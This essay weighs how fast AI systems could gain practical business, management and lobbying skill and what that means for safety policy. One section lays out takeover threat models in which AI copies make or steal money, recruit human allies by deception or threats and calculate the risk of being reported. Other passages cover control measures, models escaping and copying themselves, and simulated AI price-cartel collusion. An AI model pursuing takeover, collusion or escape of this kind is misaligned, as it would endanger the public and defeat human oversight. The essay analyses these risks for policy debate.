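A thousand copies of an AI can hold a thousand sales calls in a day, but they cannot make an election come sooner. Suppose that learning a job takes $H$ hours of practice that the AI can do in any order, divided among $m$ copies. Suppose it also takes $s$ rounds of trying something and waiting for the result, each lasting a time $L$, where each round depends on the one before. The total time is then

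$$T=\frac{H}{m}+sL.$$

A 20-year career contains about 50,000 hours of practice, which 1,000 copies of an AI could get through in about two days. If the AI chief executive also has to see how customers respond to three successive pricing policies, and customers renew their contracts once a year, it needs three years and two days. A million copies would shorten the practice to about three minutes, but testing the pricing policies would still take three years.

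An AI could shorten the wait by choosing its experiments better, so that it needs fewer rounds. It could also watch other companies, where some contract comes up for renewal every day, although this would not help with a policy that nobody had tried. And it could look for early signs, since a customer who stops answering emails in March will probably leave in December. But early signs can become misleading once the AI acts on them. If it offers a discount to every customer who stops answering, customers may stop answering to get the discount.

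According to Transformer, both sides mostly agree that experiments of this kind would remain slow even after a fully general AI arrives. For example, an AI might have to wait 60 years to find out which medicines slow ageing. Narayanan and Kapoor add that experiments on people and organisations have social downsides, so societies will probably not let AI companies run as many as they want.

### A shop, a manufacturer and a bill

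How much an AI can gain from running many copies depends on the job.

| Job | A quick result | A slow result |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | A sale, within minutes | The Christmas season, once a year |
| Large manufacturer | A sales call, within an hour | A new factory, after about five years |
| Bill in Congress | A call to a member's office, within an hour | A final vote, after up to two years |

Shopkeeping should be the quickest of these to learn. Suppose 10% of visitors buy something, and the AI wants to know whether a new window display would raise this to 11%. It would need about 30,000 visitors to find out with reasonable confidence. One shop with 100 visitors a day would take ten months to get that many, but a chain of 1,000 such shops could do it in a day. The chain would still have only one Christmas a year to learn from, but an AI that learned from examples as well as people do might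 become a good shopkeeper within months if people gave it enough shops to run.

At the manufacturer, the AI could quickly become good at the frequent parts of the job, such as negotiating with suppliers or noticing which factory managers hide bad news. It would learn much more slowly how to decide whether to build a factory, but human chief executives also make few such decisions and learn little from them. The AI might therefore be at least as good as an average human chief executive long before it had practised the whole job.

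Lobbying experience would be the slowest to gather, because a bill that has not passed when a two-year Congress ends has to start again. In 2017 Congress considered two bills that would have set national rules for self-driving cars, and neither became law. The R Street Institute favours light regulation, and its *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* blames bad-faith arguments by safety advocates, who had warned that the public would become crash test dummies. A thousand AI lobbyists could have answered every argument the same afternoon, but if they had still lost, they would have had to wait for the next Congress to try again. They could save time by promoting similar bills in all 50 states at once and learning from the first states to vote, though their opponents would learn from the same votes.

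### Practice inside an AI company

An AI company sells to customers, buys chips, hires staff and signs contracts, so its AI could get a good deal of real business experience inside the company. Reed concedes in a footnote that programming is an exception to his argument because Anthropic is its own customer, and that the same is true of some marketing, communications and legal work. The exception may be larger than he allows, since a company with thousands of employees also has to set budgets and settle disputes. Working there would teach an AI less about other industries and almost nothing about winning votes.

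This makes more plausible the fear Cotra describes in her discussion with Narayanan, that companies will apply AI almost exclusively to building better AI, so that most of its effects on the outside world come late and all at once. She cares less about when AI will replace the last human worker than about where its first explosive consequences will appear. These may well come from harmful uses, which regulation and customers' wishes restrain less than other uses. She would much prefer a world where AI needed billions of examples for each job, because harms would then appear in small forms first and people could practise dealing with them.

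Narayanan thinks this outcome is unlikely. Cotra asked whether he would change his mind if outsiders could look inside the AI companies and saw AI systems leading teams, handling purchases and moving large sums of money. He said this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views.

If Reed is right, progress will come slowly, through deployment. He concludes that organisations with data on real economic activity have far more power than they realise, and that Europe especially should take notice, because it has a lot of industry but little chance of building superintelligence. He also thinks AI companies may take over whole industries one at a time, to get the data by doing the work themselves. A firm that sells its data has little reason to consider the risk to everyone else, so governments that wanted to use the data holders' power for safety would probably have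 to set conditions on the sales.

Reed's suggestion that policymakers pay too much attention to automated AI research is less convincing. Even if an AI must learn management in the outside world, how quickly it learns depends on its learning algorithm, and a much better algorithm would probably come from automated research.

### Whether a takeover needs these skills

An AI that wanted to take power might not need to be good at business or politics. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems no more capable than humans would be dangerous if enough of them worked together against people. He estimated that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies for a year. These copies could make money, steal it by hacking, and recruit human allies through payment, deception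 or threats.

On this view, the AI lobbyist's inexperience hardly matters. An AI with money could hire people who already know how to run a factory or talk to a senator, just as someone who needs a contract hires a lawyer instead of studying law. It could also stick to what it does best, such as programming and hacking. Both give quick feedback, so an AI can practise them inside a data centre, and a cyberattack can succeed without anyone's goodwill.

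Hiring also takes judgment, and an inexperienced employer is easy to cheat, as customers of Anthropic's office shop showed. An AI could compensate by trying many people and keeping the good ones, but this would be dangerous if its plan were secret. If each person it approached had a 2% chance of reporting it, it would have only a 36% chance of approaching 50 people without being reported. Hiring people who didn't know what they were working for would be safer, but they could only do work that looked innocent.

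The usual reply is that people would have AI on their side too. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people working with its help. They make an exception for games such as chess, where speed matters so much that a human can do little better than defer to the program, but they think few real tasks are like this. People can also restrict what an AI can do by giving each system access only to what its task requires, monitoring it, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set limit. Narayanan told Cotra that we should assume every model can escape and copy itself. He would rather have weak models do so early, so that society could build up something like an immune system before strong ones arrive.

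Cotra answered that AI defenders might not be loyal. If many powerful systems shared the same bad goals, they might coordinate against people instead of keeping one another in check. Claude Opus 5 formed price cartels in simulation, which is weak evidence that AI systems can collude, though its successor avoided them.

The outcome would also depend on whether the defenders' AI was as good as the attacker's. If companies release their best systems as they build them, banks and governments will have similar ones. In Cotra's scenario, banks and governments would have much weaker models. The AI's inexperience would be a serious handicap in a slow contest over laws and markets, where people would have the experience, the property and the legal authority. That handicap would help people much less against an attack on computer networks that was over in an afternoon.

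### What *AI 2027* and the safety frameworks watch for

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, mostly assumes that practical skill follows from research skill. Reed notes that the scenario goes from fully automated coding to systems "vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task" within a year. Its fictional company does collect data, though, paying billions of dollars for people to record themselves doing long tasks, much as Davidson suggests. In one of its two endings, officials come to rely on the AI's advice and let it build factories. The AI therefore gets much of its practice with people's permission, which seems a more realistic way to gain experience than thinking alone.

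Kokotajlo later pushed his forecasts back by a few years, which he said felt like "a better prognosis from my doctor". Transformer reports that he has since moved them 11 months earlier.

AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out the abilities that call for extra precautions, have moved in a similar direction. According to Reed, the companies used to judge the risk of losing control mainly by whether a model could copy itself and survive on its own, but gradually shifted their attention to the ability to do AI research in 2024 and 2025. The companies have disagreed about political skill. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, and said it would handle the problem partly by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying. That September Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Neither change covers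 skill at running a business.

A threshold for AI research makes sense if Davidson is right, because it would give people warning before an AI could learn everything else. If Reed is right, one model could cross that threshold years before it could manage anything, while another could become very good at persuasion through ordinary use without ever crossing it.

### The cost of being wrong

If governments wrongly assume that an AI could pick up these skills quickly and out of sight, they might hold back useful technology needlessly. For example, Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars have prevented 841 crashes that would have injured someone, a benefit that would have been lost if a rule had kept them off the roads. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, whose problems are more likely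 to be familiar ones such as inequality. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, they also think that safety laws written now would aim at the wrong targets. Failed attempts to pass such laws also do political damage. Narayanan points to SB 1047, a fairly weak Californian safety bill that united powerful companies and principled critics against it.

If governments wrongly assume that AI can't acquire these skills, they would wait for warning signs, such as a series of botched product launches and clumsy lobbying campaigns, that might never appear. Some precautions also work only if taken early. Cotra imagines a trial in 2027 which finds that AI can talk high-school students through making smallpox. Officials would then wish they had restricted openly released models in 2025, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

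Let $p$ be the chance that an AI could gather the missing experience quickly and unseen. Let $C$ be what a precaution costs if it proves unnecessary, and $B$ the net benefit if it proves necessary. The precaution is worth taking if

$$p>\frac{C}{B+C}.$$

If the benefit would be 99 times the cost, a chance of just over 1% is enough to justify a precaution. Since $B$ could include preventing a catastrophe, this seems to justify almost anything. Narayanan objects that the same reasoning could justify expensive preparations for an alien landing, and he wants measurable evidence of danger before governments act. He also thinks that many proposed safety measures make the world more fragile, because they prevent the small failures from which people would learn. If he is right about a particular measure, $B$ is negative and no value of $p$ can justify it.

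The formula favours measures that impose little burden and are unlikely to backfire. Cotra and Narayanan disagree about restricting open models, but both want AI companies to reveal more about how they use AI internally. The companies could report how many business decisions AI makes without human approval. They could also report which firms have sold their data, since Reed expects the missing skills to come from that data. They would have to report often, because if Davidson's estimate of four months is even roughly right, an AI could go from beginner to expert between annual reports.
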